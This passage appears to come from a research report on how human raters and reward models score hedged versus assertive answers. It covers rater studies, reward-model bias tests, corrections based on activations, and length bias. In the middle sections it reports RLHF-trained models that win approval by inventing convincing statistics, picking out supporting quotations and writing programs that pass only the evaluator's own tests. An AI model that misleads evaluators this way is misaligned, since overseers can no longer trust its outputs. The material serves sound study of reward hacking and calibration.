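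Participants relied on plain statements 86% of the time, on strengtheners 89%, and on hedges only 9.5%. So when an assistant omits a hedge, readers rely on its answer almost as much as if it had said it was sure. The reward model, however, scored plain statements and strengtheners far apart, so its scores don't simply track how much people rely on an answer.

The average for hedges comes mostly from very strong ones, many of which combine an admission of doubt with "maybe". Milder phrases had much less effect on reliance.

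| Opening of the answer | Share of participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| I'm not sure, maybe it's | 4% |
| Maybe it's | 16% |
| I think it's | 44% |
| I'm pretty sure it's | 52% |
| I believe it's | 64% |
| I'm fairly confident it's | 72% |
| I'm confident it's | 92% |

An assistant could use this range to convey intermediate levels of confidence, but readers would not all interpret the middle phrases the same way. With 25 participants, each person accounts for four percentage points. The figures also do not measure satisfaction.

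Three further groups of 25 participants played 50 rounds each, seeing Marvin's full answer and learning after each round whether their decision had been right. Relying on a correct answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and looking the answer up scored zero. For the first group, Marvin used strengtheners for correct answers and hedges for wrong ones, and participants made the right decision 97% of the time. The other two groups saw five misleading answers in the first 20 rounds, after which Marvin's wording was accurate again.

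| Misleading answers in the early rounds | Right decisions in misleading rounds | Right decisions in accurate rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers with strengtheners | 76% | 86% |
| Right answers with hedges | 66% | 98% |

Needless hedging led to more bad decisions at the time, but participants recovered from it almost completely. After false confidence, they continued to make more mistakes and also relied more often on hedged answers, all of which were wrong in that group's game. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the researchers excluded the worst-performing fifth of participants to remove people who weren't trying. Hedges were also unusually useful in the game, because every hedged answer was wrong except for five in one group's game, so participants lost nothing by ignoring the rest. In the exam tests, about a third of hedged answers were right, and a reader who ignored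 all hedged answers would have missed those.

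## How raters judge assertive and tentative answers

In the trivia game, players learned after each round whether Marvin's answer was right, but raters who score an assistant's answers usually have to check the answers or guess. Experiments on human advisers show how much this feedback matters and help explain why raters miss so many errors in assertive text from language models.

### Confident advisers and uncertain advice

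Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, asked college students to compare two fictional financial advisers, each of whom had estimated the chance that several stocks would rise. One adviser was reasonably well calibrated and the other was overconfident. In all three experiments the students tended to prefer the overconfident one. An adviser's confidence also affected how much the students thought the adviser knew and, in the last experiment, how often they thought the adviser had correctly predicted whether a stock would rise.

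Price and Stone describe the confidence heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people assume that a more confident adviser knows more and is right more often. Suppose two advisers each pick the right direction for 7 stocks in 10, but one states 70% confidence in every pick and the other states 95%. Only the first is calibrated, yet someone using the heuristic would choose the second.

In *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, Gaertig and Simmons (2018) tested whether people dislike uncertain advice or only advisers who sound unsure of themselves. They ran 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In the first six, people recruited online predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games and earned more if they were right. Each piece of advice came from a different adviser and was always good because it was based on betting markets. The researchers independently varied how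 confident the adviser sounded and how certain the advice was. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording, and an economics blog post, *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), quotes the results for each type.

| Type of wording | Rating compared with a confident, certain prediction ("The Chicago Cubs will win this game") |
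|---|---|
| I am not sure, but I think that the Cubs will win | Lower |
| The Cubs will probably win | Lower |
| I am 57% confident that the Cubs will win | About the same |
| There is a 57% chance that the Cubs will win | Higher |
| There is about a 57% chance that the Cubs will win | Higher |

In the last two studies, participants chose between an adviser who made a certain prediction and one who gave an approximate chance. More than four in five preferred the uncertain advice, whichever adviser gave it. When the second adviser gave it, 82.4% chose that adviser, and when the advisers swapped styles, only 16.2% did. Participants in the earlier studies were no less likely to follow uncertain advice than certain advice. In later experiments, Gaertig and Simmons (2023) had advisers put a range around a numerical estimate. In all but one of those studies, participants leaned towards adopting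 the adviser's forecast over their own more often when it came with a range, though the difference wasn't always significant.

These results suggest that an assistant's choice of hedge matters. "I'm not sure, but I think the bridge collapsed in 1879" has the form that participants marked down, while "There's about a 65% chance that the bridge collapsed in 1879" resembles the one they liked. However, the preference for percentages may not carry over to recorded facts. Nobody can know in advance who will win a baseball game, so an adviser who says 57% may sound like an expert, but an assistant that gives a percentage for the date of a bridge collapse might just sound as if it failed to look it up.

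It's also unclear why participants marked down advice that used "probably". The word describes the game rather than the adviser's state of mind, so a dislike of unsure advisers doesn't obviously explain it. A preference for numbers doesn't obviously explain it either, since participants did not mark down advice that the Cubs were "more likely" to win.

### When people find out who was right

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, showed that the advantage of confidence can reverse. Participants judged a confident and an unconfident witness to a car accident. According to the magazine *The Psychologist*, they at first found the confident witness more credible, but found the unconfident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. In follow-up work, MacCoun, Spellman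 and Tenney argue that people presume a confident speaker is likely to be right until they get evidence about how well the speaker's confidence matches the facts.

That would reconcile the witness results with the confidence heuristic, provided they differ because of what people could find out. Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013) tested this directly in *Cheap talk and credibility* by asking participants to estimate people's weights from head-and-shoulders photographs. A fictional adviser, who had supposedly seen a full-body picture, then named a ten-pound range and gave a confidence level, which averaged 95% for confident advisers and 30% for tentative ones. Accurate advisers named the right range for five photographs in a row, while inaccurate ones missed by two to four ranges each time.

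The second study had 377 participants in three groups. One group learned after each photograph how far off the adviser had been, one never found out, and one could buy the information for a lottery ticket. Participants could earn at most two tickets per photograph. The table gives average credibility ratings for the first two groups.

| What participants learned | Confident adviser | Tentative adviser |
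|---|---|---|
| The adviser was right | 4.41 | 4.27 |
| The adviser was wrong | 2.39 | 2.98 |
| Nothing | 3.54 | 3.20 |

When participants knew the adviser was right, tentative advisers scored 0.14 points lower than assertive ones, which was not a significant difference, but when they knew the adviser was wrong, tentative advisers scored 0.59 points higher. An adviser who matched confidence to accuracy would therefore do well with participants who knew whether the adviser was right. When participants did not learn this, tentative advisers scored 0.34 points lower, and the adviser's accuracy made no difference.

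Sah and colleagues also measured how far participants moved their own estimates towards the advice, where 1 means adopting it completely. Without feedback, the average was 0.93 for confident advisers and 0.60 for tentative ones.

The group that had to pay for feedback is perhaps the closest to paid raters, who can check an answer but lose time by doing so. These participants bought feedback 22% of the time. Confident advice made them less likely to check, with 35% of those who had a confident adviser buying feedback at least once, compared with 53% of those who had a tentative one. Participants who never bought feedback moved 0.83 of the way towards confident advice and 0.42 of the way towards tentative advice. Among those who did buy it, confidence made no difference (0.67 and 0.68), although they may have been more careful to begin with.

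In this group as a whole, confident advisers had more influence but were not rated significantly more credible. Ratings can therefore miss some of confident wording's influence on what people do.

*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* reports that people also treat variation in an adviser's confidence across several predictions as a sign of expertise. An adviser in these experiments could therefore seem more expert by being less confident on average but varying more. This is encouraging for matching style to confidence, but a rater who compares two answers to one question doesn't see how an assistant's wording varies across questions.

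### How crowdworkers rated assertive text

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that people rating language models also trust assertive text too readily. They began with 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and answers to "how to" questions. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error, and another gave each text an overall score from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the overall score the most, much more than factual errors did.

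The researchers included some answers to different prompts to check that raters were paying attention. Raters correctly marked these as irrelevant, but they also marked them as less factual, despite instructions to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and his co-authors suspect that raters first form an overall impression of an answer, which affects how they judge each kind of error.

To vary assertiveness, the researchers added an instruction, hidden from the raters, to the prompts of five models. One version told the model to respond in a "cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic, and another to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", as if very knowledgeable. Crowdworkers marked errors in the answers. The researchers then carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

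| Instruction to the model | Answers that crowdworkers marked as factually wrong | Answers that the researchers marked as factually wrong | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tentative | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The researchers judged assertive answers wrong about twice as often as tentative ones, but crowdworkers marked assertive answers wrong less than a third as often as tentative ones. A developer who relied on the crowdworkers would have mistaken the assertive style, the least accurate, for the most accurate.

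The last column is a rough upper limit on the share of errors that crowdworkers caught, because some of the answers they marked as wrong may have been right. If tentative wording made them suspicious of correct answers too, they caught fewer than 57% of the errors in tentative text. The researchers also knew what they were testing, and they acknowledge that the ratings behind their own counts are not strictly unbiased. But these problems would have to be very large to explain the gap for assertive text.

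Crowdworkers were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they checked less than they could have. They earned £0.60 per pair of answers, and median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking each pair for seven kinds of error. They also missed mistakes they could have found without searching. In assertive text, they marked 2.6% of answers as misrepresenting information in the request, such as an article to be summarised, while the researchers marked 19.3%.

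Raters also tended to give assertive answers higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68 between assertiveness and quality. The instruction to be assertive raised quality scores only slightly, while the instruction to be tentative produced the worst-rated answers, so raters were mainly penalising tentativeness.

But the tentative answers differed from plain answers in content as well as wording. The tentative instruction increased the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24%, so the researchers left refusals out of the error comparison above. Even answers that weren't refusals could be less useful. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and described how to make regular gin instead. A rater could mark that answer down just for not addressing the question. The tentative answers also tended to be shorter and make fewer claims, which probably explains why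 fewer of them contained errors. The experiment is therefore better evidence that assertive wording hides errors than that raters penalise hedges.

Hosking and his co-authors also suspect that RLHF improves models' answers but increases their assertiveness even more. When they plotted each model's quality against its assertiveness, Llama 2 13B Chat was more assertive than other models of the same quality, while Cohere's Command 52B was less assertive. Llama 2's developers had used RLHF, while Cohere had fine-tuned Command on preference scores without reinforcement learning.

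This would fit the amplification argument, but the models also differed in size and training data, and the researchers call the evidence preliminary. Two of the three researchers worked at Cohere, whose model scored well. Still, the comparison shows that raters don't always prefer the more assertive model, because Command 52B also had the highest average quality score of the five (3.72, compared with 3.52 for Llama 2).

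### If raters check hedged answers more closely

The earlier calculation of when hedging pays assumed that raters catch the same share of errors in plain and hedged answers. The results on advisers and crowdworkers suggest that they catch more in tentative ones. Let $q_{\text{plain}}$ and $q_{\text{hedged}}$ be the two detection rates. The chance $p$ that the answer is right, the cost $h$ of a hedge and the reward $m$ for a hedged answer with a noticed error are as before. The average rewards are now

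$$\text{plain: } 1 - (1-p)\,q_{\text{plain}} \qquad \text{hedged: } 1 - h - (1-p)\,q_{\text{hedged}}\,(1-h-m)$$

so the gain from hedging is

$$(1-p)\left[q_{\text{plain}} - (1-h-m)\,q_{\text{hedged}}\right] - h$$

With the same illustrative values, $h = 0.2$ and $m = 0.3$, and the crowdworkers' 21% and 57% as detection rates, the term in square brackets is $0.21 - 0.5 \times 0.57$, or about -0.075. Because this term is negative, hedging always results in a loss, and the loss grows as the answer becomes less likely to be right, from 0.21 at a confidence of 90% to 0.25 at 30%.

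Preference training would then work against confidence-matched style. If a model starts by hedging 30% of its answers and $\beta$ is 0.1, training reduces this to about 5% on high-confidence questions and 3% on low-confidence ones. Hedging does harm here because it leads the rater to notice errors that would have gone unseen in a plain statement, and the credit for admitting doubt is too small to compensate. When the detection rate was 50% for both hedged and plain answers, the model still hedged 25% of its answers to low-confidence questions.

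The result depends on how much credit raters give. If $m$ is 0.5 instead of 0.3, the bracket becomes slightly positive, and the trained model hedges on about 7% of the low-confidence questions and 6% of the high-confidence ones. The detection rates are also rough, because the crowdworkers' tentative text differed from ordinary text in other ways besides its hedges. But if raters trust plain statements and scrutinise hedged ones, preference training is less likely to keep hedges where they are needed.

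### How training on approval makes errors harder to spot

Preference training can also change the errors a model makes. As described earlier, Wen and colleagues found that raters with limited time accepted more wrong answers on a reading task after RLHF. The study covered two tasks and three rewards. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the choice was right. In the programming task, 10 students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests.

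For the reading task, one reward model was trained on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two simplest tests, which roughly imitated how the students checked programs.

| Task and training reward | Change in approval after RLHF | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
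|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Approval, the share of outputs that evaluators judged correct, rose in all three cases, while the models' actual correctness barely changed. In the first case, evaluators ended up less accurate than random guessing. The evaluators didn't put in less effort, since readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds, up from 540).

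The increase in approval doesn't seem to come from removing hedges. In the paper's printed examples, the model writes "I think Answer B is right" both before and after training, but the trained model supports its choice by inventing more convincing statistics and picking out quotations that seem to support it, and it contradicts itself less. In one programming example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but failed the evaluator's first test.

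The study therefore shows that training on approval can make wrong answers more persuasive without making the model more accurate. It does not show that raters dislike tentative wording. Hedging on the wrong answers would have warned raters, but the reward gave the model no incentive to hedge.

In an appendix, Wen and colleagues report training the models to be correct instead. The reading model earned a reward only for choosing the right answer, and the programming model only for passing every test. On a random sample of 160 of the 250 questions in each task, correctness rose, but approval rose only slightly or fell. The reading model's reward did not depend on the quality of its explanations, which were generally unconvincing, so evaluators often chose "unsure". On the programming task, evaluators became more confident and better calibrated.

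A developer who compared these models by approval alone might therefore choose a persuasive model over a more accurate one. An assistant that matches its style to its confidence could be at the same disadvantage when raters can't tell which answers are wrong.

After RLHF, more evaluators accepted wrong arguments with 100% confidence, but they may have been less sure than they reported, because the study's pay scheme deliberately discouraged choosing "unsure". On the programming task, a fully confident judgment earned $9 if right and $1 if wrong, while "unsure" earned $2. Someone with even odds of being right would therefore average $5 by claiming certainty. The researchers warn against treating these answers as true probabilities.

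### Better raters and better instructions

Hosking and his co-authors suggest that developers select a group of raters and give them training and incentives, write precise instructions with several examples, or carefully combine different raters' judgments. They did not test these remedies.

Wen and colleagues gave their evaluators some training and incentives. After 10 practice examples, the researchers dropped half of the 20 programmers and 10 of the 45 readers, particularly readers who blindly agreed with the model. The remaining readers earned $3 for each correct judgment and $1.50 for each wrong one. They still accepted 65% to 70% of wrong answers after RLHF. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether the training helped, but this much was clearly not enough. Participants in the weight-guessing experiment were also paid for accuracy, and they still trusted confident advisers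 when they had no feedback.

Instructions may change what raters give weight to. Hosking and his co-authors compared overall scores from people who had just checked an answer for a list of errors with those from people who had not. The first group's scores correlated more strongly with almost every kind of error, which suggests that a checklist makes raters take errors more seriously. However, the first group also marked the errors, so a bad first impression could have affected both their scores and the errors they marked. A checklist also can't help with errors that raters don't notice, and the crowdworkers who missed at least nine in ten factual errors in assertive text were using one.

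Giving raters the facts looks more promising. In the weight-guessing experiment, free feedback made confidence hurt inaccurate advisers instead of helping them. For a question like the date of the Tay Bridge collapse, a developer could similarly show raters a verified answer before they score, so that they could penalise a firm wrong answer more than a hedged one. Many requests have no reference answer, though, and for those raters would need enough time and knowledge to check the claims themselves.

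## How recent reward models score hedged answers

During preference training, a reward model scores far more answers than any team of raters could read, so its biases reach the assistant even where raters might have disagreed with its scores. Zhou and colleagues tested only one early reward model, on unfinished sentences. In *One Bias After Another* (2026), Fein, Lamparth and colleagues tested that model and four newer ones on complete answers. Hedges generally lowered the scores of both right and wrong answers, and the newer models penalised hedges more than the old one did.

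### The models, the questions and the ideal order

Three of the five models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 family and are built on the language models Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 0.6B. The fourth, from the Allen Institute for AI (AllenAI), is also built on Llama 3.1 8B, and the fifth, the old OpenAssistant model, is built on DeBERTa. When the paper appeared, the Llama-based Skywork model topped the leaderboard of RewardBench 2, which tests whether reward models pick the better answer. The three Skywork models share a training recipe, and *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) stresses how important their preference data are, so a quirk in those data could affect all three.

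The researchers used about 27,000 questions from four sets: MMLU, the exam Zhou and colleagues also used; GSM8K-MC, a multiple-choice version of a set of school maths problems; PlausibleQA, which pairs factual questions with tempting wrong answers; and 18 varied tasks from the BigBench collection. Each answer had a plain version and a hedged one. For the Tay Bridge question, these would be "The answer is 1879" and "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 1879". Both versions make the same claim, so a difference in score can't come from hedged answers being wrong more often, as it could in the human preference data.

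Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model capable of the task should score the answers in this order:

$$r(\text{right, direct}) \ge r(\text{right, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, hedged}) \ge r(\text{wrong, direct})$$

A reward model that followed this order strictly would make it worthwhile for the assistant to match its style to its confidence. For example, rewards of 1, 0.8, 0.3 and 0 would match the earlier illustration with a judge who catches every error, where hedging earns a higher expected reward when confidence is below 60%. The last inequality is necessary because hedging gains the assistant nothing unless it reduces the penalty for a mistake.

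### How much the hedge cost

On average, all five models ranked the two wrong answers in the opposite order. In the table, accuracy is the share of comparisons in which a reward model scored the right answer above a wrong one. The last column gives the average across the four question sets.

| Reward model | Loss of accuracy when the right answer had a hedge | Pairs of wrong answers in which the hedged version scored higher |
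|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 34% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 13% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 26% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 5% |

The paper's text gives the average loss as 22.6%, but this is the mean of the five losses above, so it is in percentage points. The detailed results imply that average accuracy fell from about 66% to 44%, a relative drop of about a third.

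DeBERTa lost the least accuracy partly because it picked the right answer only about half the time even when both answers were direct. But it also scored the hedged version of a wrong answer above the direct version in a third of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the very large gap that Zhou and colleagues found. Their use of unfinished sentences probably exaggerated this model's penalty for hedging.

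The four newer models scored the plain version of a wrong answer higher in 74% to 95% of pairs, whereas raters in the older preference data favoured plain texts only slightly. These findings are compatible, because a reward model that had perfectly learned a slight preference would score every plain answer a little higher and so rank it first every time. The loss of accuracy is a better measure of how strongly the models penalise hedging, because it shows how often a hedge lowered an answer's score by more than being wrong did.

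The newer models also penalised hedges on answers they already scored poorly. On questions where they ranked a wrong answer above the right one, they scored the right answer higher without the hedge in 74% to 94% of cases. This suggests that $m$ in the earlier formula, the reward a hedged answer keeps when the judge detects an error, is below zero. If so, hedging would never increase the reward, however many errors the judge detected.

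The AllenAI model was the one exception on PlausibleQA, where it scored the hedged version of a wrong answer higher in 63% of pairs. It favoured the direct version of the right answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% when it had ranked them wrongly. This is close to the behaviour Fein and colleagues ask for, and it came from ordinary training. But the same model scored the direct version of a wrong maths answer higher in 94% of pairs, so how it scores hedges on one kind of question is weak evidence of how it scores them on another.

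All these results also come from tests of a single hedge. Reward models might treat other hedges, such as approximate percentages, differently, as Gaertig and Simmons's participants did. The hedge adds seven words to a very short answer, and the researchers didn't compare it with a confident preamble of the same length. Part of the penalty may therefore be for having any preamble, as in Zhou and colleagues' test.

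The tests also leave out questions with no agreed answer and long answers that hedge one detail. All five reward models are public, and the ones companies use to train commercial assistants may behave differently.

### Removing the hedge from the score

Fein and colleagues tried to correct the bias without retraining the models. A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called activations, which its final layer turns into a score. The researchers set aside between 500 and about 1,200 questions from each set and recorded the activations at the end of each hedged and direct answer, just before the final layer. They averaged the activations of the hedged answers, subtracted the average for the direct ones and scaled the difference to a length of one. The result, $p$, is a direction that represents the hedge. For any answer with activations $a$, they then removed the part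 that lies along $p$:

$$a_{\text{new}} = a - (p \cdot a)\,p$$

Suppose each answer had only two activations, averaging (3, 4) for hedged answers and (1, 4) for direct ones. The difference is (2, 0), so $p$ is (1, 0). If the final layer multiplies the first number by -2 and the second by 1, then adds the results, the average hedged answer scores -2 and the average direct answer scores 2. Removing the part along $p$ turns both averages into (0, 4), which scores 4. Real answers vary around these averages, so the correction removes the typical effect of the hedge but leaves differences between individual answers.

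The next table shows how often each model scored the right answer higher without the hedge than with it, before and after the correction. It separates questions by whether the model had ranked the direct answers correctly.

| Reward model | Remaining loss of accuracy | Direct version scored higher, model correct | Direct version scored higher, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | -3.6 points | 70%, then 59% | 54%, then 40% |
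| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | -1.5 points | 99%, then 63% | 91%, then 39% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 1.8 points | 97%, then 68% | 92%, then 48% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.5 points | 95%, then 72% | 74%, then 33% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.8 points | 98%, then 65% | 94%, then 39% |

The penalty almost disappeared, and the models now tended to favour direct wording for answers they ranked correctly and hedged wording where they had been wrong. But the tendency was modest. Skywork Qwen 8B was almost neutral on the questions it got wrong, and on the maths questions it still scored the direct version higher 61% of the time. For wrong answers, the hedged version now scored higher in 46% to 70% of pairs, while the ideal order requires 100%.

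The corrected score also depends on whether the reward model scores the answer as correct, which may not match the assistant's internal confidence. If the assistant is unsure of a date that the reward model scores as correct, a firm answer will still tend to earn a higher reward than a hedged one.

The correction can also go too far. In another test, the researchers attached a label of low, medium or high confidence to the answers, much as Leng and colleagues had done in 2024 with numerical scores. They then measured the correlation between the label a reward model favoured and whether the model had picked the right answer. For Skywork Qwen 8B, removing the label directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39. For Skywork Llama 8B, full removal cut it from 0.35 to 0.13, while half-strength removal left it unchanged. A reward model's response to confident wording can contain information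 about correctness, which a strong correction can remove.

### What RewardBench 2 can't detect

On RewardBench 2, correcting for hedges changed the accuracy of the four newer models by at most 0.6 points, while DeBERTa's accuracy fell from 26.4% to 24.2%. The paper reports an average of 70.1% before and after the correction, but its figures for individual models imply a small drop to 69.8%. The correction also affected answers without the stock phrase. It changed which answer a model favoured in 257 cases. GPT-5.1 rated the uncertainty expressed in these answers from 1 to 10, and the newly favoured answers averaged 3.29, compared with 2.40 for the others.

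But accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, whereas preference training also depends on the gaps between them. In one Skywork model, the correction for hedges shrank the average gap between better and worse answers on RewardBench 2 from 20.2 to 5.2. Unless the developer lowered $\beta$ to match, the penalty on drifting from the starting model would weigh about four times as much relative to the reward, weakening the training signal for every other quality too.

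Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that benchmark scores on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a correction has removed a bias, shifted the pressure onto a related one or made answers worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. The outcome also depends on which answers the assistant writes once it trains on the corrected reward. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose among new answers after correcting for length, but not after correcting for hedges. We therefore don't know whether an assistant trained on the corrected scores would hedge more often, or on the right questions.

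In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) extend the idea by preparing corrections for several traits, including confidence and length, and choosing which to apply to each new dataset. Combining corrections raised the average accuracy of five reward models on three bias benchmarks by 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 points. Assistants trained with a corrected model also became less wordy and flattered less. However, the accuracy gains combine several traits, so they don't show how much better the models scored hedged answers.

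### Long answers and the side effects of brevity

Fein and colleagues tested length on the original maths problems behind GSM8K-MC. They compared wrong solutions averaging 184 words with correct ones averaging 171, and then with padded versions of the correct ones averaging 477.

| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct solution | Accuracy, padded correct solution | Accuracy, padded solution after correction for length |
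|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa strongly favoured the longer text. The newer models penalised it, and Fein and colleagues suggest that efforts to remove the earlier bias toward length went too far. Some of the penalty may be fair, because a padded solution can be harder to read and the small model that padded it may have introduced mistakes.

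Newer reward models don't penalise length in every setting. On RewardBench 2, all four still tended to score longer answers higher, with correlations from 0.27 to 0.47, perhaps because the longer answers were often better. Among 64 answers to the same everyday request, the correlations were small, from -0.06 to 0.13. A somewhat shorter answer might therefore score only slightly lower with these models, but even the concise maths solutions were much longer than "Probably 1879".

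Pushing an assistant towards brevity can also affect its confidence. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model with the Skywork Llama 8B reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens in an answer. With the largest deduction, average answer length fell from 204 to 170 tokens, and the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia fell from 56% to 41%, and its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones less well. They note that a length penalty discourages hedging. At 8 points per 100 tokens, a ten-token hedge lowers the reward by 0.8 points. Matching style to confidence would shorten only the answers the model is unsure of, but a uniform length penalty also encourages it to leave out the warning that it is unsure.

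Without a length penalty, 600 steps of training on this reward model's scores left the assistant's stated confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, even though the reward model had lost 27.1 points of accuracy when right answers carried a hedge. A reward model's strong bias against hedges therefore doesn't always make an assistant more overconfident. However, Lamparth and colleagues measured stated confidence, and the assistant could have dropped phrases like "I think" without changing the confidence it stated. The training requests were also mostly general instructions, which may give an assistant few occasions to hedge.

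### Vague answers, abstentions and deliberate penalties

An assistant can also avoid commitment by being vague. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested four reward models trained on an earlier Skywork dataset. They took answers to 100 mostly scientific questions and rewrote them to make many broad claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, one specific answer says that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes, while the vague version says that exercise "supports health". The reward models scored the vague version higher more often than people preferred it, and their rankings differed from the majority human judgment on over half of the pairs.

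Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements may attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove wrong. If so, a reward model that marks down "I'm not sure, but I think it was 1879" could push an assistant towards a confident but vague remark about Victorian engineering. No study here compares those two answers directly. Retraining the reward models on extra pairs that favoured the less vague answer reduced their disagreement with people on vagueness by about 23 points and barely changed their overall benchmark scores.

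Reward models may also differ in how they score confident wording. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for inspecting these models, reports that a Skywork model penalised such wording while ArmoRM rewarded it. But the test used only two pairs of answers, so it is weak evidence against the much larger study by Fein and colleagues.

Developers can also rank answers themselves. For *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026), researchers built 1,220 preference pairs from legal questions and source texts. When a text didn't contain the answer, they always ranked abstaining above attempting one. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a fixed rule that penalizes abstention when a question has an answer. A correct answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0 and "I don't know" -1. When the question has no answer, abstaining earns 0.3, or 1 if the model also explains correctly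 what is missing. If a model has even odds of answering an answerable question correctly, abstaining raises its expected score only when it is at least 83% sure that no answer exists, or 60% if it can always explain what is missing. When it knows that a question has an answer, guessing earns more than abstaining.

Some designers penalise hedges on purpose because models can hedge to game the reward. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) describes a method for training image-captioning models in which a judge compares the claims in different captions. A model could try to exploit that judge by hedging everything, so the method sets an allowance of uncertain phrases based on the caption's length and cuts the reward by about 10% for each extra phrase. Five extra hedges reduce the reward by 39%. The rule counts phrases without checking whether the model had good reason for doubt, so extra hedges are penalised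 as much in a caption of a blurred photograph as in a caption of a clear one.

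## Whether shorter answers lose approval

An assistant that is unsure about the Tay Bridge collapse could answer just "1879" instead of hedging, and add the storm and the lost train only when it is sure. Judges have often favoured longer answers, but most experiments change the length of every answer, not just the doubtful ones.

### How much of RLHF's early gain came from length

By 2023 several teams had noticed that models write longer answers after RLHF. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the improvement from RLHF this extra length explained. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets. WebGPT contains human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, Stack ranks answers to technical questions by upvotes, and RLCD pairs better and worse replies that a language model wrote under different prompts.

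The researchers sorted answers into bins 20 tokens wide and compared rewards before and after RLHF within each bin. Gains within a bin must come mostly from something other than length. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at how close an answer came to a target length $L$:

$$\text{reward} = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
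|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the preferred answer was longer | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Average tokens before and after RLHF | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| Win rate over the starting model, ordinary RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The 2% for WebGPT is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. A stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, and the share of the gain that didn't come from longer answers rose to 15%. Longer answers still accounted for most of the gain on that dataset.

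WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers only slightly, yet RLHF more than doubled the average length. The reward model had exaggerated the preference. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. It gave similar scores to both answers in most training pairs, but where the scores clearly differed, the longer answer usually scored higher, even when people had chosen the shorter one. This fits the argument that training can amplify a slight stylistic preference. Raters in other datasets favoured plain texts over hedged ones by about as much as WebGPT's raters favoured longer answers, but the comparison is limited because a hedge is either present or absent, while length can keep growing.

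The win rates come from language models that simulate human preferences, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these models may favour longer answers. But length alone doesn't explain the results. On WebGPT, taking the longest of eight answers from the starting model gave an average of 141 tokens and a win rate of 48%, while the model trained on the length formula averaged 118 tokens and had a win rate of 56%. Training for length therefore seems to have improved the answers in other ways, perhaps by making them more descriptive.

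Shortening answers sometimes loses very little approval. On WebGPT, three changes to training each cut the average answer from 230 tokens to between 127 and 139, and the resulting models won 48% or 49% of comparisons with ordinary RLHF. On RLCD, models that averaged 72 to 82 tokens instead of 94 won only 41% to 44%. On Stack, however, balancing the data so that longer answers had no advantage produced a model that averaged 148 tokens, fewer than before RLHF, and beat the ordinary RLHF model 57% of the time.

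These models are old, and some newer reward models penalise verbosity. The Stack result suggests that penalising verbosity need not hurt approval, at least for technical questions, where a reader may just want the fix.

### How leaderboards correct for length

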